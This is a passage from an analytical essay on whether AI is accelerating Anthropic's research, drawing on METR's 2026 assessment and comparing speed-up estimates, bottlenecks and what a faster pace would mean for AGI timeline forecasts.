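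Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the fourfold claim is very unlikely to be literally true. AI would have to be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings. Employees could also write code four times as fast without the company doing nearly four times as much research, if the code then has to wait for a free chip or the results have to wait for someone to decide what to do with them.

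### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the best outside evidence so far. Its staff spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for these reviews, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

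Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, figures on the efficiency of its algorithms, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to an online guide to the ECI, AECI combines hundreds of mostly internal tests of about 300 models, and its scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. The guide describes fitting one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then comparing the slopes.

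METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had made about as much progress on these tests in one year as in the previous two.

METR's overall judgment is more cautious than the measurement alone would suggest. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Some of its staff disagreed with one another about how to interpret the evidence.

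Anthropic had reported smaller speed-ups shortly before. According to Zvi, the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a figure of at least 1.5, and a later one for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three of these models between July and October. Someone looking only at released models could reasonably conclude that there was one jump, with Mythos, and no lasting change of pace.

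METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current speed-up to AI, about 80% according to Infobae, though it considers that share very uncertain. At 80%, AI would have added about 0.7 to the measured pace of 1.9 times the earlier rate, and without it Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

People still direct the research at Anthropic. METR learned that AI helps mainly as an assistant, though it saw some signs that AI working alone will soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary of one of METR's conclusions, that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". That conclusion fits METR's NanoGPT speedrun experiment, in which models working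 alone found only small improvements.

In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence. A company whose staff all worked 12 times as fast would presumably have made far more than two years of progress in a year, unless something else limited its progress.

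METR looked for such obstacles in algorithms, training compute, experiments and data. It found no evidence of any that would prevent further progress during the next 12 months. This is evidence against Erdil's second objection, but METR's limited confidence weakens it. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding also covers only 12 months, a short period for a forecast of the 2040s, and growth in computing power may slow a few years from now.

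Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to verify and promised a report by Anthropic "in the coming weeks".

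The assessment still deserves a good deal of weight because, according to Zvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, now thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

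AI is one of several things that changed at Anthropic. METR thinks other causes played a large part in the acceleration when it began in late 2025. It also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast.

A company can also go faster by spending more. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but research also uses staff, experiments, data and the chips that run AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading AI companies has been growing two- to threefold a year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it could grow that much again only if it is still below 1%.

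The speed-up's implications for later years depend on its cause. If Anthropic doubled its pace because each new model makes research easier, the next models should raise the pace again. If it did so by moving a large part of its computing power and money to AI agents, the faster pace may last but stop increasing. Both could be true. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI, but this doesn't separate the two causes, because running far more copies of an AI also counts as using AI. Figures for spending on each input would help, and Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish them.

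The measurement also leaves out much of what people mean by AGI. AECI mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so AI progress in programming and mathematics could double in speed while progress in managing people or running long projects with vague goals hardly speeds up.

### What a faster pace does to a date in the 2040s

Suppose a forecaster thinks that at the old pace of progress, AGI would arrive at the start of 2045, leaving 18 years of work at the start of 2027. If AI research then runs at a constant 1.9 times that pace, the work takes about nine and a half years, and AGI arrives in mid-2036, about eight and a half years earlier than the original forecast.

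That assumes AI speeds up all the remaining work equally. The table shows what happens if AI speeds up only part of the work and researchers do the rest at the old pace. The columns for 1.3 and 3 use the low and high ends of METR's plausible range, and the last column uses the tenfold speed-up Erdil considered.

| Share of the remaining work that AI speeds up | 1.3 times as fast | 1.9 times | 3 times | 10 times |
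|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2040 | 2036 | 2033 | 2028 |
| Half | 2042 | 2040 | 2039 | 2036 |
| A fifth | 2044 | 2043 | 2042 | 2041 |

Even a speed-up at the low end of METR's range moves the date by four years if it applies to all the work. A tenfold speed-up of only a fifth of the work moves it by no more than that. The share of the work that AI can speed up therefore matters about as much as the size of the speed-up.

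The table may even overstate the effect, because it assumes that researchers finish one part before starting the other. If they work on both at once, and the hard part alone would take until 2045, speeding up everything else doesn't change the date. Forecasters who already allowed for AI's help with research would also need to subtract that help from their estimates before applying the figures.

Cunningham and colleagues build the same distinction into their model. "Narrow" capabilities help improve algorithms, while "broad" ones are useful in the wider economy. Narrow capabilities can accelerate by themselves, because only they feed back into better algorithms. Broad ones also accelerate only if better algorithms keep improving them at about the same rate, which might not happen if practical work needs data that nobody has collected. Mathematics and computational chemistry could then advance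 rapidly while less orderly fields progress slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term.

Progress on narrow tasks could still lead to progress on broader ones. An AI skilled at improving algorithms might discover one that learns from a few examples and keeps learning while people use it. Researchers could test such an algorithm on well-defined tasks, even though it would mainly help in jobs without them. Continual learning is one of the best candidates for the missing idea that would explain a late arrival of AGI, and Anthropic and OpenAI can set their agents to work on it.
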